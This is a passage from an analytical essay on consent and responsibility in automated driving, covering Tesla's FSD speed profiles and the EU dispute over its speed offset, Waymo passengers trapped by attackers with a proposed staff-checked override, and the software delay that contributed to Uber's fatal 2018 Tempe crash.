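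Scholars still debate who should decide. Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo published a book on the question in 2025, *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. Jan Hölzer, of Hamburg University of Technology, cites the book and observes that the literature still concentrates on unavoidable crashes. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, instead studied everyday traffic in which nobody's life was at stake. They asked 457 professional ethicists to judge a driver's actions, varying his character, whether he obeyed the traffic rules and whether there was a collision. The ethicists tended to reach similar verdicts even when they held different moral theories.

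Cecchini and colleagues think that this agreement makes it feasible to build shared ethical judgements into cars. This is encouraging because a planner's weights mainly affect ordinary driving. But the driver's character had the most consistent influence on the verdicts of both ethicists and lay people, and a car has a character only in the loose sense that it has a driving style. People may forgive a driver who speeds to get an injured passenger to hospital, and it is not obvious what a planner would have to do to be forgiven in the same way.

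## Tesla's driving profiles and the driver who answers for them

Unlike Contissa and colleagues' ethical knob, Tesla's driving profiles are already on the road, and they affect other people's safety on every trip. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes on motorways and city streets while a person in the driver's seat watches. In the United States, that person picks one of five "speed profiles", which determine how fast the car goes and how often it changes lanes. Tesla regards that person as the driver whatever the car does. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the Model S manual, states, "You are driving Model S at all times."

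### Five names and no numbers

The columnist Larry Magid, in *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, describes trying four of the profiles in his own car.

| Profile | Description in the manual | What Magid found |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth | Drives under the speed limit | Kept to the limit |
| Chill | Uses slower lanes, few lane changes | A couple of mph over |
| Standard | Drives at normal speed, matches the flow of traffic | 70 mph in a 65 zone, 30 mph in a 20 zone |
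| Hurry | Drives faster, more lane changes | 75 mph in a 65 zone |
| Mad Max | Drives faster than Hurry, more lane changes | Did not dare to try it |

The 20 mph zone was outside a school. Magid had checked that no children were around, and the car drove past at 30 while its screen showed the correct limit. Sloth is the default, so a driver has to choose to go faster. But only Sloth's description mentions the speed limit, and "normal speed" gives drivers little warning that the car may exceed the limit by 10 mph near a school.

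Until October 2025, drivers could set how far above the speed limit the car might go, but version 14 of the software replaced that setting with the less precise profiles. Fred Lambert, who edits an electric-car news site, describes one result in Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket*. He was showing the system to two friends in Quebec, with the profile set to Standard, when the car reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. The police stopped him less than two minutes after he had switched the system on. Under the old software, he would have allowed 15 km/h over the limit, and the car would have stayed at about 65 km/h.

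Tesla removed the setting on purpose. Magid quotes one of its engineers, Phil Duan: "Turns out max speed was still too complicated, so we deleted it altogether." EVANNEX's *Tesla Just Confirmed Max Speed Control Is Not Coming Back to FSD* reports that in August 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's AI software, ruled out bringing it back. He wrote that "Max speed control is an anti pattern", a programmers' term for a popular but bad solution, and that Tesla was working on learning users' "implied preferences" instead.

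Implied preferences are a form of tacit consent, so O'Neill's warning about it applies to them. A driver who lets the car do 78 without braking may like that speed, or he may not have noticed it because he is talking to his friends. If the software treats his inaction as approval, it could start driving faster without his ever deciding that it should.

### When the name stays and the behaviour changes

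In the United States, Tesla can send out new software without a regulator's prior approval (Electrek, 2026). Tesla's manual tells owners to install updates as soon as they become available. The car keeps the driver's last selected profile, but it may drive differently under that profile after an update. After one update, a reviewer at Teslarati complained of a sizeable gap between neighbouring profiles and thought that Hurry now went no more than 10 mph over the limit on highways. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026) that changes from one update to the next are sometimes large. Some owners found Standard too fast, while others found that even Mad Max drove below the limit.

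Suppose a driver tries Standard for a month, likes that it goes about 5 mph over the limit, and leaves it on. An update then raises that to 12 mph. If she had agreed to whatever Tesla chose to call Standard, her permission would cover the new speed. Faden and Beauchamp accept broad permissions of this kind, but only from someone who understands how much she is letting others decide. She would learn from the manual that updates will upgrade the system, but not that they may make Standard faster.

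More likely, she agreed to the driving she had seen. In that case her consent ended with the update, although the car keeps driving as if she had renewed it. The written description doesn't show which driving she agreed to, because "normal speed" could mean either 5 mph or 12 mph over the limit.

Tesla could fix this fairly easily by publishing a top speed for each profile and asking drivers again whenever an update raised it. A message like "Standard may now drive up to 12 mph over the limit" would be enough. Drivers would ignore these messages if they came with every update, so Tesla should keep them for changes that add risk. A maximum speed set by the driver wouldn't need them, since 65 km/h is the same speed in every version of the software. That is probably a better reason to restore the old control than the speeding tickets are.

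### What Tesla can say about learned driving

Ordinary cruise control holds the speed that the driver sets. FSD's driving can't be reduced to a one-sentence rule like this, because a very large set of learned numbers in its neural network jointly produces each movement. No line of code permits 78 km/h on a particular street in Quebec, so engineers have no such line to copy into the manual. Tesla's *Article 39*, a web page of evidence for European regulators, calls the method "a continuous probabilistic optimization" and argues that it is incompatible with traditional rules-based regulation.

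A company can still put a fixed cap on what the network does, and a cap is easy to disclose. The company can offer only descriptions, test results and statistics for the network's behavior below the cap.

Tesla's manual warns drivers never to predict where the system will stop or continue through an intersection, because its behaviour may appear inconsistent. It also says that the car's screen may not show everything the system takes into account. These warnings may keep drivers alert, but a driver who follows them can agree only to supervise an unpredictable machine, not to a particular way of driving.

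The test results are more useful. Tesla's staff repeatedly drove set routes through six European cities and recorded every time the safety driver had to step in. The system handled 99.7% of pedestrian crossings without help, but only 92.9% of stop signs. A driver who knows that trained staff had to take over at about one stop sign in 14 knows to be ready to brake at stop signs. The manual says only that "in rare cases" the car may not respond properly to a stop sign or traffic light.

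Crash statistics are harder to interpret. In North America, Tesla reports 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. Tesla acknowledges that these figures do not control for weather, darkness or congestion, and that people may choose to use FSD on easier trips. In Europe, test drivers covered about a million miles with no collisions that Tesla attributes to the system, but this is weak evidence of safety. At the rates Tesla gives for manually driven cars in Europe, those cars would have had about 0.8 minor collisions over the same distance and mix of roads, so they would have had none about 45% of the time. Tesla staff also drove about two million miles manually without a collision.

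Tesla's study of speeding barely covers the people it matters to most, those outside the car. The company took 708 random samples in which a European test car was exceeding the speed limit it had detected. After leaving out slow traffic, it found that the car was at or below the median speed of nearby vehicles in 98% of cases. Every sample had another vehicle close by, going the same way, so the study provides no evidence about a Tesla alone on a street that somebody is trying to cross.

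### Whether choosing a profile makes the driver responsible

The Autopian explains the legal puzzle by comparing FSD with cruise control. A driver who speeds on cruise control has set that speed himself. With FSD, the software picks the speed, but the driver picked a profile that can break the limit. He can also brake at any moment, and he has been told in the manual that he is driving. On this view, selecting the Standard profile is enough to make him answerable for how the car drives under it.

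Lambert accepts most of this and says he will pay the fine. But he thinks "responsibility runs both ways", so if Tesla wants him to answer for the speed, the company should let him set it.

His reply is persuasive as a complaint about design but weaker as an excuse. He could not set the rule in advance, but he could override it, and a car takes several seconds to accelerate from 50 to 78 km/h. A driver watching the speedometer had time to stop it. The excuse is stronger when the car makes a sudden mistake. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), points out that the system reacts faster than a person in some situations, so the driver has to anticipate its errors. If his hands are off the wheel, he must first take hold of it, possibly while it is turning. It is reasonable to hold a driver responsible for a speed he could see and correct, but much less reasonable to hold him responsible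 for a swerve that ended before he could reach the wheel.

Some manufacturers might prefer to have the driver accept responsibility in advance on the car's screen. Pattinson, Chen and Basu (2020), in *Legal issues in automated vehicles*, examine whether a court would uphold such an agreement. They start from a British common-law doctrine, *volenti non fit injuria*, under which someone who willingly accepts a known risk cannot later claim compensation for it. The doctrine does not protect the maker of a defective car. When the car works as intended, the doctrine protects the maker only if the driver understood the nature and extent of the risk.

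For Pattinson and colleagues, the main risk arises when the driver has to take back control. In studies they cite, drivers could put their hands on the wheel within 1.5 seconds but needed 8 to 40 seconds to refocus on the road. At 78 km/h, a car covers about 170 metres in eight seconds. Those times come largely from research on drivers who were free to do something else. FSD requires constant attention and uses a camera to check for it, so its drivers should recover faster. But people are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails. In March 2026, American investigators concluded that overreliance on assisted driving systems had contributed to two fatal crashes, according to the European Transport Safety Council's letter *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026).

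Pattinson and colleagues doubt that tapping "I agree" shows any understanding of this risk. The message appears when the driver is already seated and wants to leave, and designers try to make agreeing effortless. People routinely skim or ignore terms online. They also forget what they have watched. During an emergency on a Southwest Airlines flight in 2018, many passengers struggled to use their oxygen masks despite the safety demonstration. This evidence is indirect, and Pattinson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had properly tested how drivers respond to such messages in cars.

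They propose training in real cars, perhaps leading to a special licence, and research into what drivers absorb from screens. American practice is still close to the arrangement they criticised. To enable FSD, the owner parks the car and touches "Yes" after, in the manual's words, "carefully reading and understanding the popup window". The manual recommends practising how to disengage the system away from other traffic, which is the kind of practical training they favour, but nobody checks whether owners do it. Tesla suspends the system for a week after five "strikeouts" for inattention, but this doesn't show whether attentive drivers understand what they are supervising.

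The Dutch version goes further by requiring owners to pass a safety quiz before the system will start. A quiz can show that a driver knows a fact, but not that he can grab a moving wheel in time. An American quiz should cover how fast the Standard profile may go on a 30 mph street, but the manual gives no figure.

### Europe's dispute over speeding

European regulators approve a system before the public can use it. On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD after more than a year and a half of testing. The system did not fully comply with United Nations rules on driver assistance, so RDW used Article 39 of an EU regulation, which allows exemptions for new technology that is at least as safe. The approval applied only in the Netherlands, but other member states could recognise it. RDW emphasised that the driver remains responsible and must be able to take over immediately,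 even with hands off the wheel.

The European version has no Sloth or Mad Max, but it had two other functions that could take the car over the speed limit. Speed Offset let the driver allow the car to exceed the detected limit by up to 50%. Contextual Max Speed adapted the car's speed to surrounding traffic when the detected limit seemed uncertain or wrong. Speed Offset is much closer to the control that Lambert wants back, because the driver chooses a number.

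Traficom reports two justifications for the offset. The software sometimes misreads the speed limit and would otherwise drive too slowly, and Tesla argues that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic when everyone else is speeding. Traficom observes that the offset also lets drivers speed deliberately.

Sweden was the first to object. In a letter of 30 April, reported by Reuters and reprinted in Claims Journal, the Swedish Transport Administration asked the EU's Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles to reject FSD unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits, arguing that systematic speeding by automated systems "risks undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits". Denmark and Estonia allowed the system. A spokesperson for the Danish road authority said that drivers have full responsibility, including for keeping to the limit, and an Estonian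 official gave a similar reason. According to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion*, Tesla similarly argued that the human is ultimately in control and can take over at any time.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, objected to the procedure as well. In its letter, also dated 30 April, it complained that the committee meets behind closed doors and gives outside groups no formal opportunity to ask questions or state a position. These groups could not see all the evidence either. In June, newmobility.news' *Sweden asks EU to reject Tesla FSD over speeding issues* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data. In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW said it had checked Tesla's data independently and carried out more than 1,000 test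 runs of its own, but could not publish everything because some of it was commercially sensitive.

ETSC's position paper *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*, published on 29 September 2026, called on the Commission and member states to reject both speed functions. According to the German transport ministry, Tesla had agreed earlier that month to rename the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" and to exceed speed limits by no more than 10% (Schock, *Tesla-FSD*, 2026). Germany's transport minister then backed EU-wide approval. On 3 November, RDW confirmed that it had approved the lower cap (Afonso, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, 2026). The new name will appear on the car's display and in the manual.

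Both changes improve consent. The name "Assisted Driving" makes clear to a buyer that he is the driver, which a buyer of "Full Self-Driving" learns only by reading further. Jakobi notes in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the offset now also returns to zero every time the car starts. A European driver who wants to speed therefore has to set it again on each trip, while an American who chooses Hurry keeps that setting from one trip to the next.

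The committee had not voted by early December. Twelve member states had recognised the Dutch approval, but a letter from the Commission indicated that everyone involved still thought further technical changes were necessary. A vote may take place on 15 December. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. If the proposal fails, the existing national approvals will lapse after six months.

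The Danish and Estonian answer settles whom to fine, but not why a driver should be able to permit the speeding, since speed limits also protect people outside the car. Suppose a pedestrian steps out about 21 metres ahead of a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h, the car stops just in time. At 55 km/h, the most a 10% offset allows, it hits her at about 25 km/h. At 75 km/h, which the original offset allowed, it hits her at about 60 km/h.

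When the driver turns up the offset, he can accept the extra risk to himself, and perhaps the fine, but he can't accept the pedestrian's risk for her. The offset may still be justified if the system prevents enough other crashes, because she could then be safer among Teslas doing 55 than among human drivers, many of whom speed anyway. But the driver's agreement does not support that argument, which depends on evidence about pedestrians that Tesla's study of speeding did not collect.

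## The robotaxi passenger who cannot make the car move

A Tesla driver is responsible for the car's driving because he can brake or take the wheel at any moment. A passenger in a Waymo robotaxi can do neither. Waymo's rider rules prohibit sitting in the driver's seat or touching the steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger who wants to get away from someone depends on the car and the company.

Late one night in May 2026, Sherman Watson was in the front passenger seat of a Waymo at a stoplight in San Francisco's Marina district when two men approached. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599*, one of them grabbed the bumper, and the car stayed still while the pair climbed on it and smashed its windows. Watson told the San Francisco Chronicle that the attack lasted about ten minutes. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) summarises his account, in which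 he could not sound the horn or get customer service to move the car, and thought his life was in danger as the windscreen shattered.

Waymo refused to give Watson the car's video, telling him he had no proper legal justification. The police classified the attack as "malicious mischief", and Barmann reports that officers can't seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo presses charges. The public record of those ten minutes is therefore mostly Watson's own account.

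*Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times) describes a similar but better-documented attack in January. A man punched the windows of a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other passengers, tried to lift the car, and yelled that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. They called 911 and Waymo's support line. Support said it would not manually direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that the passengers would be fine with the doors locked. After about six minutes, bystanders began cheering the man on, which distracted him, and he moved far enough away for the car to leave. A police report supported Fulop's account. A Waymo spokesperson called the incident very unfortunate but rare, and said support staff had stayed on the phone throughout.

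### Why the car stays where it is

The decision rule is that the car does not drive at people. This protects everyone who crosses in front of a robotaxi, including children and people who cross illegally, whatever their reason for being there. But it also means that anyone can hold the car in place by standing close to it.

People have worked out that a robotaxi's caution towards those outside it can work against the passenger. In 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo in San Francisco and demanded the phone number of the woman inside, KQED reported. In Los Angeles, five men on e-bikes surrounded another Waymo for about five minutes, banging on the windows and demanding that the passenger open up. The San Francisco District Attorney charged a man who allegedly stamped in the windscreen of an occupied Waymo in August 2025.

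SFist (2026) asks whether the car should have moved away from Fulop's attacker even at the risk of hitting him or a pedestrian. A taxi driver would probably have done so, and someone who attacks a car has a weaker claim to its protection than someone crossing the road. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner applies a similar idea when it gives less weight to risks faced by people who helped cause the danger.

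It can be hard to tell who is an attacker. A woman running from a violent man might bang on the window of the nearest car. InsideEVs' *‘Poor Dude': L.A. Man Spots Someone ‘Trapped’ Inside a Waymo* describes a man who shook a robotaxi to try to free the person inside. Software that treated shaking as an attack might have driven into him. A company could reasonably decide never to let its cars make that judgement by themselves, but it would still have to decide whether a person may make it.

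### What the staff and the rider can do

Waymo told the US Senate that its remote assistants answer specific requests from the car, for example about how to get through a construction zone, and do not directly control it (Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026)). Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a passenger safety plan filed with California's utilities regulator in January, describes an exception. Specialists on the company's Event Response team can reposition a car remotely "in very limited circumstances", such as moving it from a motorway lane onto the shoulder, at very low speed and over a very short distance. They can also authorise police officers to drive the car manually.

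Waymo has some ability to move its cars remotely and has decided when its staff may use it. So when support told Fulop that nobody would direct the car away, it was describing more than a technical limit.

The rider has more controls than Watson's account might suggest, but few of them help in an attack.

| Control | What it does | Use when someone is holding the car |
|---|---|---|
| Pull over | Ends the trip at a safe spot | None, since the car has already stopped |
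| Change destination or pull ahead | Sends the car somewhere else | None until the car can move |
| Lock door | Keeps the doors shut | Helps for as long as the windows last |
| Rider Support | Connects to an agent, typically within 60 seconds | The agent can talk, watch and call the police |
| 911 button in the app | Calls the emergency services | Police come, but perhaps too late |
| Horn | Sounds from the car's screen or the app | May attract help |

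The horn is puzzling because Waymo listed it as a new feature more than three months before the attack on Watson. According to the plan, riders "may be prompted" to honk or to report an urgent need for support. Perhaps the button never appeared on his screen, or he could not find it while men were breaking the glass. An emergency control should always be in the same place.

A passenger can also get out, but for Fulop that would have meant facing an attacker who was trying to open the doors. When riders in a different incident complained that the car would not let them leave, Waymo said they could have exited safely at any time. That is a fair answer for someone stuck in a car that has stopped awkwardly at the roadside.

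### What riders are told

The policy that Waymo's staff gave Fulop over the phone fits into one sentence, so Waymo can explain it to riders, even though a company may struggle to describe what a car that has learned to drive will do. The plainest published version is on a help page that was online in 2024, where Waymo told riders who felt threatened to call 911 and warned that the car "may remain stationary until police arrive at the scene". A rider who read the page would learn most of what matters, but not that staff would refuse a request to move the car.

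The documents riders are more likely to see are less helpful. Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs* describe the driving as "cautious and defensive" and give sudden braking as an example, but do not mention that somebody could use this caution to trap the passenger. Waymo's terms of service (2023) warn that the cars may "function erratically or improperly" and are not designed for emergencies such as getting someone to hospital. Watson's car apparently behaved as its engineers and managers had intended, and neither warning discloses that design choice.

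Under the same terms, Waymo's liability is generally limited to the price of the ride. The limit does not apply to injuries caused by Waymo's negligence or by a defect, except to the extent that the rider or a third party caused them. The rider also releases Waymo from claims arising from the acts of third parties. A vandal is a third party, so if the broken glass cuts a passenger, Waymo can argue that the vandal alone is responsible. If the car drives off and breaks the vandal's leg, he has a claim against Waymo that these terms do not limit, because he never agreed to them.

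Courts might not enforce the release in a case like Watson's. But under its terms, the company takes on more legal risk by moving the car than by leaving it where it is, even though the passenger may be in more physical danger if the car stays. This is a conflict of interest, one of the conditions that call for more demanding consent procedures, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If the law adopted Millar's proposal to treat missing consent as a product defect, a passenger could argue that the car was defective because nobody had told him it would not move.

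Disclosure about recording is better. Waymo (2026) says in its August 2026 privacy policy that it records video inside the car on every trip, but audio only during support calls or when the rider turns on the microphones. It also says it may pass information to the police. Californians may ask for a copy of their personal information, subject to exceptions, and the policy lists cabin video among the information Waymo collects. That gives a rider in Watson's position some argument for getting the footage of himself, though perhaps not of the men outside.

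Waymo's safety plan also has staff end the trip and call 911 when they notice an apparent crime by a rider. In July, Michigan Public (2026) carried an NPR report about two 15-year-olds in San Mateo who were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from a Waymo. The company disabled the car and called the police. *Waymo Calls Cops on Passengers With Assault Rifle* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it called the police again in September, on two passengers who were handling an assault rifle. Both interventions seem sensible, though they raise a similar question to chatbots that alert others, about a company acting against its user. They also show that Waymo's staff will overrule a rider to protect people outside the car, yet Fulop and Watson could not get staff to put a rider's safety ahead of that of the people attacking him.

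### Who has agreed, and to what

A new customer in California acknowledges that the service is driverless when she creates an account. She can read the terms first, and a safety video plays at the start of her first trip. These steps show that she knows there will be no driver, but not that she has thought about what a driver would do for her if someone attacked the car. Appelbaum and Grisso call this "appreciation" and count it among the abilities needed for consent.

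Her agreement is voluntary by most standards. She can usually take an ordinary taxi, and she gives up far less by refusing than a heart patient who refuses a defibrillator. Fulop stopped using Waymo for a while and said he would avoid it at night unless the policy changed. He could not have made that choice before the attack, because he did not yet know about the policy.

Well-informed people might still accept the rule. Amina Green, the woman the two men blocked in 2024, said she had felt like "a sitting duck" but still thought Waymo safer than ride-hailing, where drivers had watched YouTube at the wheel or made her uncomfortable. Anders Sorman-Nilsson, the passenger surrounded by e-bikes, thought a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. Waymo also reports 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers have over the same distance. For many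 riders, that is probably worth a small chance of being stuck. Telling them about the risk probably wouldn't ruin the business, and it would at least let them choose to sit in the back.

Consent is much weaker for everyone else in the car. Waymo's terms also bind guests, and make the account holder responsible for getting them to agree. Hardly any account holders will read an arbitration clause to a friend before a ride. Fulop's two companions faced the same attacker as he did, but by getting in they had agreed at most to the ride.

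Adults accept the terms for children, and in California an adult account holder must ride with them. But in the Phoenix and Nashville areas, teenagers aged 13 to 17 can have accounts and travel alone. A parent may have read the terms and still not be there when a stranger blocks the car. These teenagers need their own short explanation, and staff should contact them without waiting for a call.

Passengers who fall asleep pose a different problem. They may have understood the rule when they got in, so their advance consent still holds, but they cannot press anything while asleep. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* notes that the companies publish no statistics on sleeping customers or emergencies during rides. Without such figures, it is hard to judge Waymo's statement, reported by the Anchorage Daily News (2024), that harassment of riders is "extremely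 rare". Many passengers will also have been drinking, since a night out is a good reason to take a robotaxi, and they are better able to consider the rule when they set up the account than on the ride home.

### The case for a rider override

An implanted defibrillator can start treatment within seconds, and a car about to crash may have even less time. With ten minutes, an agent who answers within 60 seconds still has nine left to ask the passenger what is happening and whether he wants to leave. Watson told support what he wanted, so nobody had to predict his wishes, but support declined because the rule gave his answer no weight.

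This is a good reason to let riders overrule the car. The passenger bears the risk of waiting, can hear threats the cabin cameras do not record, and may know within seconds that the man outside is not just impatient to cross. A rider who agreed to sit in a cautious car did not necessarily agree to stay there while somebody broke in.

The case against a simple "drive away" button is still strong. A passenger at night, behind cracked glass, may not see a second person crouching by the wheel or a cyclist coming up behind. Some riders are blind and others have never driven, whereas pilots who can override an aircraft's automation have trained for it. An angry or drunk rider could use the button to frighten a slow pedestrian, and a robber in the car could use it to escape. If the car hit someone, the rider who pressed the button might also be held responsible, as Lin feared with adjustable ethics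 settings.

False alarms would probably outnumber real ones. Waymo was providing more than 450,000 paid trips a week in January 2026, or about 23 million a year. Suppose there are 20 million trips a year and one in a million involves a serious attack, for a total of 20 attacks. If riders also press the button by mistake or out of malice on one trip in 100,000, there will be 200 false alarms. In about 91% of presses, the car would be pushing past someone who posed no serious threat.

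Suppose a trained person checks each request, approves 90% of the genuine ones and refuses 95% of the others. The cars would then move 28 times a year, in 18 real attacks and 10 false alarms. The real figures, which Waymo could publish, may be very different. But if attacks are as rare as the company suggests, this check would prevent most of the harm that a direct override could do.

### A button with a person behind it

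Waymo already has most of what such a check would need. When a passenger found a loaded handgun in a Waymo in November, support passed the matter to an Event Response specialist, who spoke to him and then told the 911 operator that the passenger was innocent and had unloaded the gun (Paoletto, 2026, *Waymo Passenger Finds Loaded Handgun Riding Shotgun In Autonomous Taxi*). Staff can look through the car's cameras and play messages through its outside speakers, including a warning to stop because the authorities are on their way.

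An emergency button could connect these tools to a decision:

1. The rider presses the button, or the car itself alerts staff because someone is hitting it. The second route covers riders who are asleep.
2. A specialist turns on the sound, asks the rider what is happening and checks the views around the car.
3. The specialist warns the people outside that the car is about to move.
4. If the rider is in serious danger and there is a clear path, the specialist lets the car edge away from the attacker. Once there is a gap, the car drives itself as usual.

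An attacker can easily keep up with a car moving at 5 km/h, roughly walking pace, so driving at that speed would not end an attack. The specialist would have to open a gap large enough for the car to pull away under its own control, which is all Fulop's car needed. Watson's case would have been harder, because pulling away while a man was on top of the car could have thrown him under it. A careful specialist might have refused at that point and then approved the move a minute later, when both men were on the ground and to one side.

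The warning gives the attacker a chance to avoid the risk by stepping back, though it doesn't obtain his consent. Pedestrians seldom get that much notice from a car. A bystander who has wandered too close gets the same chance.

There are objections to giving remote staff this power. Some of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, and at a Senate hearing in February, Edward Markey raised the dangers of outdated information, foreign licensing standards and hacking (SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns*). A stolen login would be more dangerous if it could move a car towards people than if it could only suggest a route. Limiting the power to a few specialists, low speeds and paths that the car's sensors show to be clear would reduce the danger. A human decision is also of little use if company policy has already settled the answer, for example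 by requiring staff to refuse whenever anyone is nearby.

The rule for such decisions would affect people outside the car as much as riders, so a rider cannot authorise it by tapping a screen. California already has a suitable procedure. Waymo must file an updated passenger safety plan when it materially changes how it protects riders, and anyone may protest within 20 days. The January plan mentions remote repositioning only in a footnote. If a future plan specified when staff may move a car away from an attacker, pedestrians could object before the company adopted the policy, and riders could read it before they got in.

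## The Uber test car and the pedestrian who was never asked

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Californians can protest against a robotaxi company's safety plan, but people in Tempe had no such chance because Arizona did not then require a plan from companies testing self-driving cars with an employee at the wheel.

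The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and software. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's data and reconstructed what happened in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software concluded or did |
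|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects a vehicle, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects an unknown object standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 | The label switches between "vehicle" and "unknown", and the predicted path between standing still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | A bicycle standing still, then one riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | An unknown object partly in the car's lane, which the software plans to steer around |
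| 1.2 | 43.2 | A bicycle in the car's path, with no room left to steer around it. The software holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | An alarm sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The car had slowed slightly before the impact, mostly because it was due to turn right at the next junction. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

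The sensors detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Its design did not account for people who cross a road away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so her steady walk across the road registered as a series of new objects. It also predicted that unknown objects would stay where they were.

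Uber knew that people crossed in such places. Its operators reported meeting them occasionally, and their training covered it.

### The second in which the car waited

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or applying the brakes very abruptly. It then held off braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression", while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The delay ended early if the operator took over, but the software did not alert her when it started.

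If the danger remained after that second, the software calculated whether the hardest braking it was programmed to use would prevent the collision. If so, it braked. If not, it sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the speed of impact.

Whether the software classed a crash as unavoidable depended on the software's own limits. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the one-second wait began. Stopping from 43.2 mph in that distance takes a deceleration of about 8.4 metres per second squared. That was above the software's limit of 7, but the Tempe police found that the car could reach about 9 on that road. If the car had braked fully at that point, it might still have hit her, because brakes take a moment to build up force, but at much less than 39 mph.

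A second limit controlled how quickly the braking could increase. At 5 metres per second squared for every second, the software needed 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. If it had started braking immediately within both limits, the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. Uber later quadrupled the second limit, which by the same calculation would have cut the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

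Uber said it introduced action suppression because false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. Streetsblog California's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) quotes the technology journalist Timothy Lee, who explained that more cautious software is safer but less comfortable for passengers, because it slams on the brakes more often when it doesn't need to.

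Needless emergency stops are uncomfortable, and they can also cause rear-end crashes. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car. Suppose that 1,000 emergency alarms include one real pedestrian, and that each needless stop has a one-in-500 chance of causing a rear-end crash. Braking at every alarm would then cause about two such crashes, probably minor, and give the pedestrian a much better chance. Many people would accept that trade-off, though the drivers behind deserve consideration too.

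The NTSB accepted that a brief delay before braking might be technically reasonable in software that still made many mistakes. It objected more strongly to combining the delay with a refusal to brake when braking could only soften a crash. That seems right, because the fear of false alarms is a much weaker reason not to brake once the software has checked for a second and the hazard is still there.

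The unmodified Volvo would probably have missed Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed. It came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off in autonomous mode because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her path, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car began braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

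When Uber resumed testing that December, it had solved the radar problem, removed action suppression and let the car brake hard even when that would only reduce the force of a crash. It reported no increase in false alarms, although its cars were by then driving no faster than 25 mph.

### What Herzberg could have known

An accurate warning would have fitted into one sentence: "If this car detects that it is about to hit you, it may wait a second before braking." Nobody gave Herzberg or anyone else in Tempe that warning. She could have refused the risk only by staying off the roads Uber used, and she had no way of knowing which those were. Video from the car's forward-facing camera shows her looking towards the car about a second before it hit her.

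The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. An attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site. Uber's poor safety practices and Arizona's weak oversight contributed, and so did Herzberg's decision to cross there. Herzberg had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, and signs directed pedestrians to use the crosswalk.

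Someone who crosses carelessly accepts a greater risk from traffic, at least if she is able to judge it. But she expects a driver who sees her to brake. Herzberg's carelessness may reduce her claim against Uber, but it cannot count as permission for a rule she had never heard of.

### Whether road testing is research on people

Critics including Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor, regard testing self-driving cars on public roads as research on people who have not consented. Medicine has had a strict rule about consent since the Nuremberg Code, which was written in response to Nazi experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the code's statement that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential".

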